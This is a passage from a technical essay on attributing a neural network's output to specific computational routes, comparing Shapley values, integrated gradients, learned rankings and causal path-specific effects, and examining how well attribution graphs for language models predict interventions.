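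On linear models, Shapley Flow recovered the known direct and indirect effects without error. Wang and colleagues also applied it to a nonlinear model that predicted survival from the medical data of 9,932 people. For one person, three earlier Shapley-based methods gave age a credit of 0.10, 0.16 and −0.26. The methods differed in how they treated the links between age and other measurements such as blood pressure. Shapley scores therefore also depend on how one defines switching an input on. The study used a deliberately simplified causal graph, whereas the graph of a transformer is known exactly.

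### Integrated gradients along routes

Another rule, integrated gradients (2017), changes the input gradually instead of switching routes on and off. It moves the input in a straight line from its corrupted value to its clean value and measures the slope of the output with respect to each component of the input along the way. A component's credit is its change multiplied by the average slope for that component. If the model is smooth, the credits add up to the total effect.

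The method also scores routes. By the chain rule, the slope of the output is a sum over routes, and each route contributes the product of the slopes along its edges. A route's share is the change in the input times the average of this product along the line between the two inputs. A path product uses only the slopes at the clean input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which draws attribution graphs from gradients, warns that such scores reduce nonlinear interactions to a single number that holds only locally. Averaging also uses the slopes at the states between the two inputs.

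In the three-route network, H2 stays off until X reaches 0.875. Below that point only r1 has a slope, and above it the path products for r1, r2 and r3 are 1, 3 and 1. Integrated gradients therefore gives the routes credits of 1, 0.375 and 0.125, which add up to 1.5 instead of 5. The missing 3.5 comes from the jump in H2's output at the threshold, which the slopes don't capture. If H2 rose steeply but continuously, the credits would equal the path products of 1, 3 and 1, because three-quarters of every change in z comes from X. Integrated gradients would then give r3 a credit of 1, while the Shapley value would give it 2, although both sets of credits add up to 5.

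*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. Its score is the average product of slopes, which has to be multiplied by the change in input to get shares of the output. The paper uses "influence patterns" rather than listing every route. Each pattern names some of the nodes along the way and covers all the routes that pass through them in order. A greedy search starts with only an input word and the output, then adds the most influential node at each layer.

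In one task, BERT had to choose between "is" and "are" in sentences with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb. Information about whether the subject was singular or plural mostly stayed at the subject's position until the last layer, where an attention head moved it to the missing verb. Across all tasks, 75.4% of the nodes in the detailed patterns were skip connections, which carry a vector to the next layer unchanged, and the rest were attention heads.

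In six grammar tasks, the patterns contained less than two millionths of all routes, but those routes carried 14% to 21% of the positive influence. In sentiment analysis, which used a larger model, the routes in the patterns carried only 1% of the positive influence.

Lu and colleagues tested the patterns by keeping the nodes on those that favoured the right answer and setting all others to zero. Keeping whole word positions gave 96% to 100% accuracy on the four tasks about verbs, about as good as the full model. Keeping only the chosen heads and skip connections gave 56% to 70%, where guessing gives about 50%. In a task about the gender of pronouns, keeping whole word positions gave 99%, compared with 73% for the full model, probably because the test had removed nodes that favoured the wrong answer. These results support the choice of nodes more than the scores of routes, since every route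 between the kept nodes remained open.

### Learned rankings

Instead of dividing an effect, one can train a ranking. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give every component an adjustable score, initially zero. Each training step does the following:

1. It draws a random number k, the number of components to keep.
2. It converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher scores giving higher weights.
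3. It runs the model with each component's output blended between its own computation and its corrupted value, according to its weight.
4. It adjusts the scores so that the model gives the clean answer more strongly.

Because k varies, a single training run produces one ranking for circuits of every size, and each circuit contains all the smaller ones. The method also avoids trying every subset of components. Ranking a model's heads and MLP layers took 500 examples, with one backward pass each.

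The scores give an ordering, not a set of effects. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the weights unchanged, so the sum of the scores carries no information. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores are proportional to a weighted form of integrated gradients with the average subtracted. Further training can move the expected scores away from this form.

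Some networks also have no perfect nested ordering, meaning a ranking whose top routes form the best set at every size. In the three-route network, the best single route is r1, with an output of 1, but the best pair is r2 and r3, with an output of 4. A ranking that starts with r1 gives outputs of 1 and 1 at sizes one and two, while the ranking r2, r3, r1 gives 0 and 4. A method that averaged over sizes would prefer the second ranking, which puts the only route that works alone in last place.

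Matryoshka attribution leads a standard benchmark for finding circuits, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score averages performance over circuit sizes, and the full model scores 1, so Matryoshka's circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found that most of Matryoshka's advantage over their own method on this measure came from this overshoot. On a measure that also penalises overshoot, with a maximum of 12, Matryoshka's published circuits scored 1.0 and their own scored 9.1.

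Their method ranks components by effects averaged over many sets. A simple version compares sets that contain a given component with sets of the same size that do not. They acknowledge that a component with no causal role may not score zero. This version, applied to the noising effects of the three routes, gives r1 a score of −1 and r2 and r3 0.5 each, although r1 adds 1 to the output in every context. r1's score is negative because any set of the same size without r1 must contain a more damaging route in its place.

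### What one number per route cannot distinguish

An exact Shapley score is an effect in the right units, but very different networks can have the same scores. In all three networks below, the total effect is 5 and the routes' scores are 1, 2 and 2.

| Output | How r2 and r3 combine | Noising effect of r3 | Denoising effect of r3 | Shapley value of r3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + 4·x2·x3 | both needed | 4 | 0 | 2 |
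| x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 | separate contributions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x1 + 4·max(x2, x3) | either is enough | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The Shapley value here is the average of the noising and denoising effects. As a prediction of what happens when r3 fails, it is correct only for the second network.

Arora and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that a method whose scores satisfy efficiency and linearity can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes in its input. The Shapley value satisfies both conditions by design, so its scores carry no general guarantee of doing better than chance at this, even though they predict single removals exactly in a linear network such as the second one.

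Defenders of the fourth view can reply that the first network has a joint effect of 4, which any method that assigns the routes three numbers adding up to 5 must allocate somehow. Path products split it 3 to 1, and a fixed order gives it all to one route. The equal split at least has a stated justification, which is that exchanging r2 and r3 leaves the outputs of all eight runs unchanged, so a rule that uses only outputs has no basis for favouring either route.

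The path product does have a basis, because X supplies 3 of the 4 units that reach H2. But if H2 received 2X + 2·H1 instead of 3X + H1, all eight outputs would stay the same, while the path products would change from 1, 3 and 1 to 1, 2 and 2. Whether that difference should count depends on whether one wants to describe what made up the signal or what the output depended on.

I think the reply succeeds against anyone who wants a single number for each route, but efficiency alone does not require one. Gao and colleagues keep interactions as separate terms, and their parts still add up to the total effect. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* describes a decomposition with one term for each of four paths and a fifth that belongs to two of them together. One can also report both kinds of number. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots,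 calculates Shapley values for blocks of input, then measures interactions between blocks separately because the Shapley values do not show them directly.

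## Whether non-identifiability matters when every activation can be set

The noising effects, interactions and Shapley values of the three-route network all come from the same eight runs of its tree. If the network were a group of patients, a trial generally could not determine the results of four of those runs, however large and careful it was. This follows from a theorem about path-specific effects. For language models, one could draw two opposite conclusions from the theorem, either that interpretability researchers are trying to measure something that cannot be measured or that the theorem is irrelevant to their work.

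### The recanting witness theorem

The theorem is about identification, which is whether a causal quantity can be computed from the available data under stated assumptions. Steen and Vansteelandt illustrate the problem with a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent 552 others a booklet. The workshops may raise confidence, which may help people find work, and both confidence and work may relieve depression. Confidence corresponds to H1, employment to H2, and depression to Y.

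The effect along r3 is the relief that comes from jobs people found because the workshop made them more confident. To isolate it, each person would need the confidence of a workshop participant when looking for work and the confidence of a booklet reader in every other respect. Nobody can have both at once, so confidence is a recanting witness, meaning a variable that would need its treated value on one route and its untreated value on another.

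Let π be the chosen set of routes from X to Y. A variable W that X affects directly is a recanting witness for π if some routes from X to Y that start with X → W belong to π and others do not. For r3, W is H1, because X → H1 → H2 → Y is the chosen route and X → H1 → Y is not. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved that, in a model without hidden common causes, data identify the effect of π if and only if π has no recanting witness.

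The theorem is strong because it holds even when we assume that each variable has its own independent source of noise, which experiments cannot fully check. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* adds that further experiments on the variables in the graph do not help when there is a recanting witness.

The derivation in Steen and Vansteelandt's chapter shows what is missing. Adapted to r3, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted, it gives:

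P(Y = y when only r3 is clean) = sum over h, h′ and k of P(y | h, k) × P(k | X = 0, h′) × P(H1(0) = h and H1(1) = h′)

Here h is the value of H1 used to compute Y, h′ is the value of H1 used to compute H2, and k is the resulting value of H2. We can estimate the first two factors from ordinary data. The third is the probability that the *same* person has H1 = h under the corrupted input and H1 = h′ under the clean one. In a trial, we observe each person under only one input, so we learn how often each value occurs in each group but not how often the same person would have both h and h′ under the respective inputs.

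### Two models that ordinary experiments cannot tell apart

Two small models show that the result can depend entirely on the pairing. Adding noise to H1 in the original three-route network would not show this, because the network's output is the sum H1 + H2, and the mean of a sum does not depend on how its terms are correlated. H1 and H2 have to interact in producing the output.

So let every variable be 0 or 1, let H2 copy H1, and let Y be 1 if H1 and H2 are equal and 0 otherwise. The route r2 carries nothing in this example. Let U be a fair coin toss, made separately for each patient. The models differ only in H1:

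- Model A: H1 = U, whatever X is.
- Model B: H1 = U if X is 0, and 1 − U if X is 1.

| Experiment | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Set X to 0 or 1 | H1 is 1 half the time, H2 = H1, Y = 1 | the same |
| Set H1 | H2 = H1, Y = 1 | the same |
| Set H2 | H1 is 1 half the time, Y is 1 half the time | the same |
| Set H1 and H2 | Y = 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 | the same |
| Clean input along r3 only | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |

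Setting X as well does not change any of the middle three rows. In both models, each variable has the same probabilities given its direct causes, and those probabilities determine the result of every experiment that sets some variables and records the rest.

The last row differs because Y compares H1(0) with a copy of H1(1), and these are always equal in Model A but never in Model B. On the corrupted input Y is 1, so the denoising effect of r3 is 0 in Model A and −1 in Model B. The input does not affect anything in Model A. In Model B, it raises H1 in half the patients and lowers it in the other half, so the average stays the same.

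The coin affects only H1, so there is no hidden confounding. A larger sample would not distinguish the two models, because they give identical distributions.

### The edge g-formula

When there is no recanting witness, the edge g-formula computes the effect from data. It multiplies the probabilities of all variables given their direct causes, then sums over the intermediate variables. Where a probability depends on X, the formula uses the clean value if the edge from X belongs to a chosen route and the corrupted value otherwise. For r2 this gives:

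P(Y = y when only r2 is clean) = sum over h and k of P(y | h, k) × P(k | X = 1, h) × P(h | X = 0)

H2 receives the clean input directly, H1 receives the corrupted one, and no factor needs the same patient under both inputs. The main condition, edge consistency, is that each edge leaving X carries a single value. In the three-route network, r1 and r3 share the edge X → H1, so they must switch together. The formula therefore covers four sets of routes: none, r2 alone, r1 with r3, and all three. These give both the noising and the denoising effect of r2, but neither effect for r1 or r3 alone.

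An effect like that of r2 can still be useful. Steen and Vansteelandt describe a study of HIV patients in Nigeria that examined how much of a drug's effect on the virus came through patients' adherence to treatment, excluding changes in adherence caused by the drug's toxicity. Toxicity corresponds to H1, and the route of interest does not pass through it.

*Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (Ou, He and Nabi, 2026) extends the formula to repeated treatments. It requires edge consistency, independent noise and positivity, which means that the data contain the combinations of values the formula uses. The original three-route network fails positivity under observation alone because H1 always equals X, so the data never show what H2 does when X is 1 and H1 is 0. Patching H1 to 0 while X is 1 supplies the missing case, in which z is 3,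 H2 is 0 and Y is 0, as in the tree.

### Why a neural network escapes the theorem

A transformer has recanting witnesses almost everywhere. Later components and the output all read from the same residual stream, so the first component on a route usually starts many other routes. Under the theorem, the effect along a single route is identifiable only if no other route starts with the same edge. GPT-2 small has roughly 10^17 routes, and only two meet this condition: the direct route from the token to the output, and the route that passes only through the last MLP layer.

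One could conclude that patching components cannot isolate a route. For example, patching H1 always switches r1 and r3 together, and the resulting score does not show how much of it belongs to each route.

The opposite argument is that a network's functions are known, so a program can pass one value of H1 to H2 and a different value of H1 to the output in the same computation, as the tree does with its separate copies of the input. The result is exact and leaves nothing to identify.

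Both arguments can be correct because they concern different kinds of access. The theorem limits what can be inferred from the distributions that experiments produce, but the effect is still defined, and someone who has the functions can compute it. If Models A and B were programs, one could find the missing third factor by tossing the coin once, saving the result, and running the program with X = 0 and then with X = 1. If H1 stays the same, the program is Model A, and if it changes, it is Model B.

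The coin must land the same way in both runs, because in the definition used by Ou and colleagues, all versions of a variable share one function and one noise term. A single pass through a language model normally involves no randomness, so it meets this condition automatically. If a route passes through text the model samples along the way, the researcher has to reuse the same random numbers in both runs.

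In fact, the first argument claims slightly too much, because a *series* of whole-component patches can isolate a route. The noising effect of r3 takes three runs:

1. Run the corrupted input and record H1, which is 0.
2. Run the clean input with H1 set to 0, and record H2. Since z is 3, H2 is 0.
3. Run the clean input again, leave H1 at its natural value of 1, and set H2 to the recorded 0. The output is 1.

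The clean output was 5, so the effect is 4, the same as in the tree. H1 never has two values in one run. The second run records the value H2 takes when H1 is corrupted, and the third run sets H2 to that value while H1 keeps its clean value. In a transformer, the researcher would also have to hold the components between each pair of steps at their clean values to stop the change from spreading along other routes.

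*An Interventionist Approach* considers a two-step experiment of this kind, in which researchers give a patient one treatment and record the mediator, then give the other treatment with the mediator set to the recorded value. This rarely works because the first treatment changes the patient. A network doesn't have this problem because it starts every run from the same state.

### Whether a split edge counts as a manipulation

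A number we can compute does not necessarily describe a causal effect. In *An Interventionist Approach*, James Robins, Thomas Richardson and Ilya Shpitser follow the dictum "no causation without manipulation" and define effects through changes that someone could actually make. To illustrate this, they return to the example of smoking, blood pressure and heart attacks, now with a trial of giving up smoking.

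Robins and his co-authors divide the treatment into nicotine and everything else in a cigarette, rather than imagine smokers whose blood pressure is unaffected. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only through blood pressure, and the other ingredients do not affect blood pressure. The direct effect is then the difference in heart attacks between people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes and people who do not smoke. Even if nobody has studied such cigarettes, researchers can predict the result from the existing trial, provided that blood pressure and heart attacks have no hidden common causes. A later trial of nicotine-free cigarettes could show that the prediction was wrong.

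Dividing the treatment does not remove a recanting witness. Dividing the workshop in the earlier example into parts that affect confidence and parts that affect employment directly would still leave each person with only one level of confidence. In the three-route network, the division likewise has to come after H1, between what H2 reads and what the output reads.

Under one proposed standard, a division is substantive, rather than merely formal, if each part could be changed separately and would directly affect only one other variable. Splitting an edge in software meets this standard because H2 and the output read the same stored numbers in separate operations, and code can change one operation without changing the other. Anyone with the model can repeat the experiment and check the claimed effect.

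People could smoke nicotine-free cigarettes, whereas no prompt can give H1 one value for H2 and another for the output. The effect of r3 therefore does not predict how the unmodified model will respond to any prompt, but it does predict how an edited model would behave, and someone could deploy that edited model. If an engineer permanently deleted the connection from H1 to H2 in the three-route network, z would be 3 on the clean input and the output would fall from 5 to 1. This drop exactly matches the noising effect of r3 because the corrupted value of H1 is 0, which is also what H2 receives when the connection is gone.

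Route effects in neural networks therefore meet the interventionist standard, as long as we understand them as claims about what happens when someone changes the model's connections.

### Definitions that avoid the witness

Researchers without this kind of access can choose a different effect. Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, treat each edge as a channel that carries information. Their path intervention sends a new value of the input along one path and leaves all other information unchanged. Each variable after the input on the path gets a second version, which depends on the new value through the path and on the natural values of its other causes. The second version also has its own noise, drawn independently from the same distribution as the original noise.

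For r3, the new version of H1 reads the clean input and passes its value to the new version of H2, and the new Y compares the result with the natural H1. The original H1 and its new version are separate variables, so H1 no longer needs to take two conflicting values. Gong and Zhu prove that data always identify the resulting distribution, with or without a recanting witness. The definition also extends to systems with feedback loops.

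It does not recover individual-level effects. In Models A and B, the new H1 depends on a new coin toss, so it matches the natural H1 only half the time. Y therefore equals 1 in half of runs in both models, whether r3 carries the clean or the corrupted value. Comparing Y under these two values gives an effect of 0 in both models, which misses the effect of −1 in Model B. Comparing with the ordinary output instead gives −1/2 in both, even though the input has no effect in Model A.

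Recanting twins, which Díaz introduced in 2023, involve a similar substitution. A twin is a random draw from the witness's distribution that replaces the witness in one of its two roles. For r3, the output takes the twin as input, while H2 switches between the witness's own corrupted and clean values. This also gives 0 in both models, because the twin matches H2 half the time in either case.

| Effect of r3 | Model A | Model B |
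|---|---|---|
| Nested counterfactual | 0 | −1 |
| Path intervention, clean against corrupted value | 0 | 0 |
| Recanting twin | 0 | 0 |

In *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, Wu, Bai and Cui (2026) warn against this kind of substitution even when both occurrences of the witness respond to the same input. Independent draws lose the characteristics that one individual's variables share.

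A path's twin effect is zero if the path carries no effect in any individual. It has the same sign as the nested counterfactual effect if the path's effect has the same direction in everyone. The twin and nested counterfactual effects are equal if the outcome is linear with no interaction between the witness and the later mediator, as it is for H1 + H2 in the three-route network.

Outside these conditions the twin can be a poor substitute. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* compares the two definitions in 320 simulated settings, grouped into four nonlinear scenarios where effects could differ in direction between individuals. The definitions gave effects with different signs in 5% to 43% of cases and ranked the paths differently in 15% to 56%. The disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between the witness's two counterfactual values, which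 cannot be estimated from trial data. A researcher who can run the same prompt twice can observe that correlation directly, and so has little reason to use the twin.

### Where identification returns

Some people who study a language model can't set its activations. They might have only a log of activations from many prompts, each recorded once. The prompts are then like patients, and the theorem applies.

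Even without patching, a log that records every prompt in both its clean and corrupted versions is much more informative, because it shows how the two values of H1 pair up. Such a log would immediately distinguish Model A from Model B. If the noise is independent and the log contains enough combinations of values, the formula for r3 can be computed in full.

The log might also omit H1 altogether, in which case the edge g-formula for r2 fails because it needs H1. Wu and colleagues show that two proxies can take its place. Given H1 and the input, the first proxy must provide no further information about H2 or the output. Given H1, the second must be independent of the input, H2 and the first proxy. For example, the proxies could be two recordings of H1, each with separate random noise that a company had added for privacy.

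The method uses a bridge function, a function of one proxy whose average at each value of H1 equals the quantity that depends on H1. Suppose that quantity is 4 when H1 is 1 and 0 when H1 is 0, and that the proxy matches H1 90% of the time. The bridge function assigns 4.5 to a proxy value of 1 and −0.5 to a proxy value of 0. Its average is 0.9 × 4.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 4 when H1 is 1, and 0.1 × 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0 when H1 is 0. In practice nobody would know the error rate, and the other proxy provides the extra equations needed to find the function. Each proxy must vary enough to reflect every difference in H1. Even then, the method recovers only r2, because r1 and r3 still share their first edge.

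Leaving H1 out of the analysis does not solve the problem, although Gong and Zhu find it odd that recording such a variable should make an effect unidentifiable, since more information ought to help. An unrecorded H1 still affects both H2 and Y, and its noise becomes a hidden common cause of the two. Steen and Vansteelandt explain Shpitser's broader criterion for such cases, which groups variables connected by hidden common causes into districts. A district blocks identification if a chosen route and an excluded route both enter it directly from the input, even at different variables. In Model B without H1, the standard formula gives an effect of 0 for the route that avoids H2, but the true effect is −1.

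Experiments do not always reveal a hidden cause. *An Interventionist Approach* describes two hypothetical studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. In the observational study, people who tend to seek medical care are more likely to take the drug, but no clinic is available to treat its side effects. In the trial, the drug is assigned at random, but a clinic is available and the same people are more likely to use it. The tendency to seek care affects only who takes the drug in the observational study, and only how well people see afterwards in the trial. An analyst who could randomise both the study and the drug would therefore find no sign of confounding. But in a nested counterfactual that combines the observational study's drug choices with the trial's clinic, the tendency affects both who takes the drug and how well they see.

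Data can identify an effect for a whole population but not for subgroups, as an example in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019) shows. An attribution graph is narrower still, because it covers only a single prompt.

The error nodes in attribution graphs have unobserved causes. The graph shows no edges leading into them, but in the model the transcoder's errors depend on the residual stream, as the features do. Changing the prompt therefore changes features and errors together, and error nodes in different layers can share unobserved causes. A reader who has the graph but not the model cannot tell how much of a change in the output came through the errors.

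A researcher with access to the model can easily fix this by recomputing the error whenever the residual stream changes. The error is the true MLP output minus the transcoder's output, and both are known functions of the stream. The error node then becomes an ordinary component with incoming edges. Its contents remain unexplained, but the researcher can compute the effect of a route through it.

Without the model, the closest available method is in *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which allows a hidden cause to affect every variable in the graph. Bai and colleagues use it to study whether prenatal care prevents premature birth by preventing pre-eclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy. Earlier analyses found that care *increased* the risk of premature birth through pre-eclampsia. One possible reason is that they included a route on which care leads women to stop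 smoking and withdrawal makes pre-eclampsia worse. Bai and colleagues isolate the route that does not pass through smoking, and use two proxies to account for unrecorded causes such as exposure to violence.

Suitable proxies would be hard to find among a transformer's own components. One of the two proxies must be independent of the input and the named mediators, given the hidden cause. But earlier components can influence the mediators through the residual stream, and the mediators can influence later components.

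## How well linear route scores predict interventions

A researcher who can set a model's activations can compute any route's effect exactly, but a language model has far too many routes to do this for each one. Path products take much less computation, but in the three-route network they gave wrong answers whenever an experiment pushed H2 across its threshold. How often similar errors occur in a real model has to be measured, and Ameisen and colleagues tested their own graphs in several ways.

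### Ablating every feature

On 20 prompts, the team switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They compared these changes with three numbers that require no intervention: the feature's activation, its direct edge to the output, and its influence score, which also counts paths through other features. Influence was the best predictor, followed by direct edges and then activation. This is good evidence for looking beyond direct edges, but it does not show that a feature with twice the influence has twice the effect. The team correlated the logarithms of the two quantities, and that correlation would be perfect even if the effect grew with the cube of the influence.

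They also recorded how each ablation changed the features downstream. For every pair of features, they compared the source's influence on the target with the proportional change in the target's activation, ignoring the direction of the change because influence has no sign. The Spearman rank correlation averaged 0.72 over the 20 prompts. In the three prompts with published scatter plots, few pairs combined a large influence with no effect, or a small influence with a large effect.

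In a broader experiment, the team made the same change to the local replacement model and the original model at one token position, for example by altering an early feature, and compared how the two residual streams responded at each later layer. One layer after the change, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 would have that same error (2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4), so at that layer the replacement model probably gets the size of the response about right and errs mainly in its direction.

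The agreement weakens further downstream. Direction gets worse gradually, but the errors in size become what Ameisen and colleagues call catastrophic, and larger transcoders make them worse. The team suspects the frozen normalisation step, which keeps dividing by the old value when the size of the stream changes.

This matters because a route has to reach the output, which may be many layers away. Cross-layer transcoders make routes shorter. In the graph for one analogy about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 edges, compared with 3.7 when each layer had a separate transcoder. But the model may not use the shorter route. In the layer-by-layer graph for that analogy, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph omits this exchange.

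### From features to routes

A correlation between feature scores and intervention effects cannot validate the score of a single route, because each feature's score adds up many routes. For example, if features A and B both feed C and D, which feed the output, then A's score combines the route through C with the route through D, and so does B's.

| Route | Score in the graph | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
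| A → C → output | 3 | 1 |
| A → D → output | 1 | 3 |
| B → C → output | 1 | 3 |
| B → D → output | 3 | 1 |

Each of the four features has a total of 4 in both columns, so ablating features and watching the output would suggest that the graph is perfect, even though every route score is wrong by a factor of three.

Measuring C and D as well would expose the error. In a linear network, the exact signed effect of every feature on every other would determine all the edges, and therefore all the routes. A rank correlation of 0.72 between unsigned quantities provides far less information. Errors also compound along a route. If each of three edges is 20% too high, the path product is 73% too high.

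### Constrained patching

The design of the ablations makes some of the agreement automatic. A cross-layer feature is awkward to remove because it writes to several layers. Suppose it writes to layers 2 and 3, and layer 2's output affects layer 3's output in the original model. If a researcher subtracts the feature's contribution at layer 2, layer 3's output will also change, so subtracting the contribution at layer 3 too would count part of the effect twice.

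Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. Run the model normally and save its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers, and change the feature's contribution to each saved MLP output in that range.
3. Fix the MLP outputs in the range at these altered values, and let the later layers compute their own, with the attention patterns still frozen.

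Nothing inside the range can respond to the change. Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range as it goes, which captures more of the effect but accumulates errors from repeated encoding and decoding.

Under constrained patching, the linear score is almost certain to predict the effect on the first link of a chain correctly, and it is guaranteed to do so when the target feature reads the stream at the last layer of the range. The next link is therefore a better test. In the three-route network, setting H1 to 0 lowers z by 1, as the edge weight implies, but it lowers the output of H2 by 4, not by 1 as the path product implies.

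The team measured the correlation of 0.72 by patching from each feature's own layer to two layers beyond it. The figure combines pairs connected by a single edge with pairs several steps apart, so it partly reflects the near-automatic agreement of first links. A separate figure for each number of steps would be more informative.

### Suppressing the links of a chain

The 18-layer model completes the acronym prompt with "DAG", and the graph for this prompt contains a chain long enough to test. Features for "Analytics" act on the output mostly through features for saying "A" in the second position, then features for saying "DA", and then features for saying "DAG".

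The team grouped features with similar roles and multiplied a whole group's activations by −1. Suppressing "Analytics" weakened the "A" feature, which was almost certain to happen. It also weakened the "DA" features, as did suppressing "Digital". The graph implied these effects on the "DA" features, but the interventions could have failed to produce them.

Suppressing the middle of the chain gave less convincing results, since multiplying the "A" feature or the "DA" features by −1 hardly affected the output. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the "A" group contains one feature, while the "D" group contains six, and that "A" affects the output only indirectly. Multiplying the "A" feature by −5 did have an effect.

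The addition problem 36 + 59 was a sharper test because its graph has separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" in Claude 3.5 Haiku weakened the features for sums ending in 5 but left the features for "about 92" mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size did the reverse. An intervention can therefore disturb either route while leaving the other mostly intact, which no ranking of single features could show.

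The model's answers were harder to predict. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

### Steering beyond zero

Ameisen and colleagues report that they often had to multiply activations by a negative number to change a prediction. Multiplying an activation by 0 subtracts its original value once, multiplying by −1 subtracts it twice, and multiplying by −5 subtracts it six times. They suspect that their interventions capture each mechanism incompletely. A group of features may omit others that do the same job, and a constrained patch may cover only some of the layers to which a feature writes.

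This would not matter in a linear model, because one could divide the effect by the size of the change. The three-route network shows what can happen when there is a threshold. The last two columns give the fall in output per unit of H1 removed.

| H1 multiplied by | Output, real network | Output, frozen network | Fall per unit, real | Fall per unit, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2 | 2 |
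| 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| −5 | −5 | −7 | 1.7 | 2 |

At −5, the frozen network's prediction looks nearly right again, although its prediction for removing H1 is badly wrong. The jump in H2 happens only once, so it makes up a smaller share of the total effect when the change is large. An experiment at −5 can therefore confirm that a feature pushes the output in the expected direction, but not how much of the original answer came through that feature.

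The case studies also favour the graph because, for each group they suppressed, the team chose the range of layers that reduced the output most. This is reasonable for testing whether a mechanism exists, but effects selected this way are unsuitable for calibrating a score.

### Features that matter by being off

The threshold can also hide a feature completely. Suppose that, in the Michael Jordan example, a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from the form of the question and −5 from the features for known people. Its preactivation is −2, so it is off and its path products are 0. Suppressing the features for known people would raise the preactivation to 3 and might turn the answer into a refusal, but the frozen model does not show this effect.

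*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) instead decomposes the preactivation of a chosen feature in its attribution graphs for FLUX.1, an image-generation model. The graphs therefore show what suppresses the feature even when it is off. In the example above, such a graph would show the −5.

The researcher still has to work out which of millions of features to choose. Picking the inactive features with the largest incoming weights would not work well. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that features which never interact on real text can still have large weights between them, because they all share one residual stream. The usual remedy, ignoring pairs that are never active together, would discard the pairs that matter here, because a feature that reliably switches another one off is never active together with it. Ameisen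 and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that a single ablation would activate.

### Error nodes

A route can also reach an error node, where the graph stops. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the error is not spread evenly. When someone asked the model for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. Researchers could see features related to refusal but could not trace what had activated them.

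Error nodes affect predictions as well as explanations. If suppressing a feature changes the errors downstream, part of its effect reaches the output along routes that are not in the graph.

### Frozen attention

The most serious omission is attention, which in some prompts accounts for nearly all the interesting computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph contains strong edges from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it does not show that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, which is the central step in induction.

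The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph connects the letter B in the question to the answer B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

This failure cannot show up in any of the validation figures above, because the team froze attention in its ablations and also in the original model when comparing it with the replacement. The correlation of 0.72 and the cosine of 0.8 therefore describe how well the graph predicts a model whose attention cannot respond to the intervention.

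Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover part of what was missing. Before a head decides how much to attend to each position, it calculates a score for that position. The score depends on the stream at the position that is attending (the query) and the stream at the position it might attend to (the key), and it is linear in each of them separately. If both streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

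attention score = sum over all pairs (i, j) of q_i × k_j × w_ij + terms for biases and errors

Here q_i is the activation of feature i at the query position, k_j is the activation of feature j at the key position, and w_ij is a fixed weight that depends on the head.

Connecting these scores to a graph requires knowing which heads carry each edge, but in the original graphs an edge can combine billions of chains of heads. Kamath and colleagues therefore placed features in the residual stream at every layer, so that no edge passes through more than one head in succession. With this change, attributions through MLP layers are no longer linear, so the products along a route depend more on the prompt.

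On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important pairs included features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the team suppressed these features on the key side, only in the relevant heads' score calculation, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. The team had to do this in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensated. On the multiple-choice question, several heads attended to an option because its tokens carried "correct answer" features, and moving those features to another option changed the model's answer.

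A third case shows that the older graphs lose information by adding up heads. Asked whether a banana is yellow, the model says "Yes", and asked whether it is red, it says "No". For both questions, the relevant features received strong inputs from similar features on the word "banana", so the inputs alone did not explain the different answers. The difference was that one set of heads carried the information when the colour matched and another set carried it when the colour did not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side moved attention from one set to the other and flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) later tested an interaction of this kind on 129 multiple-choice questions, so the approach is not confined to single prompts.

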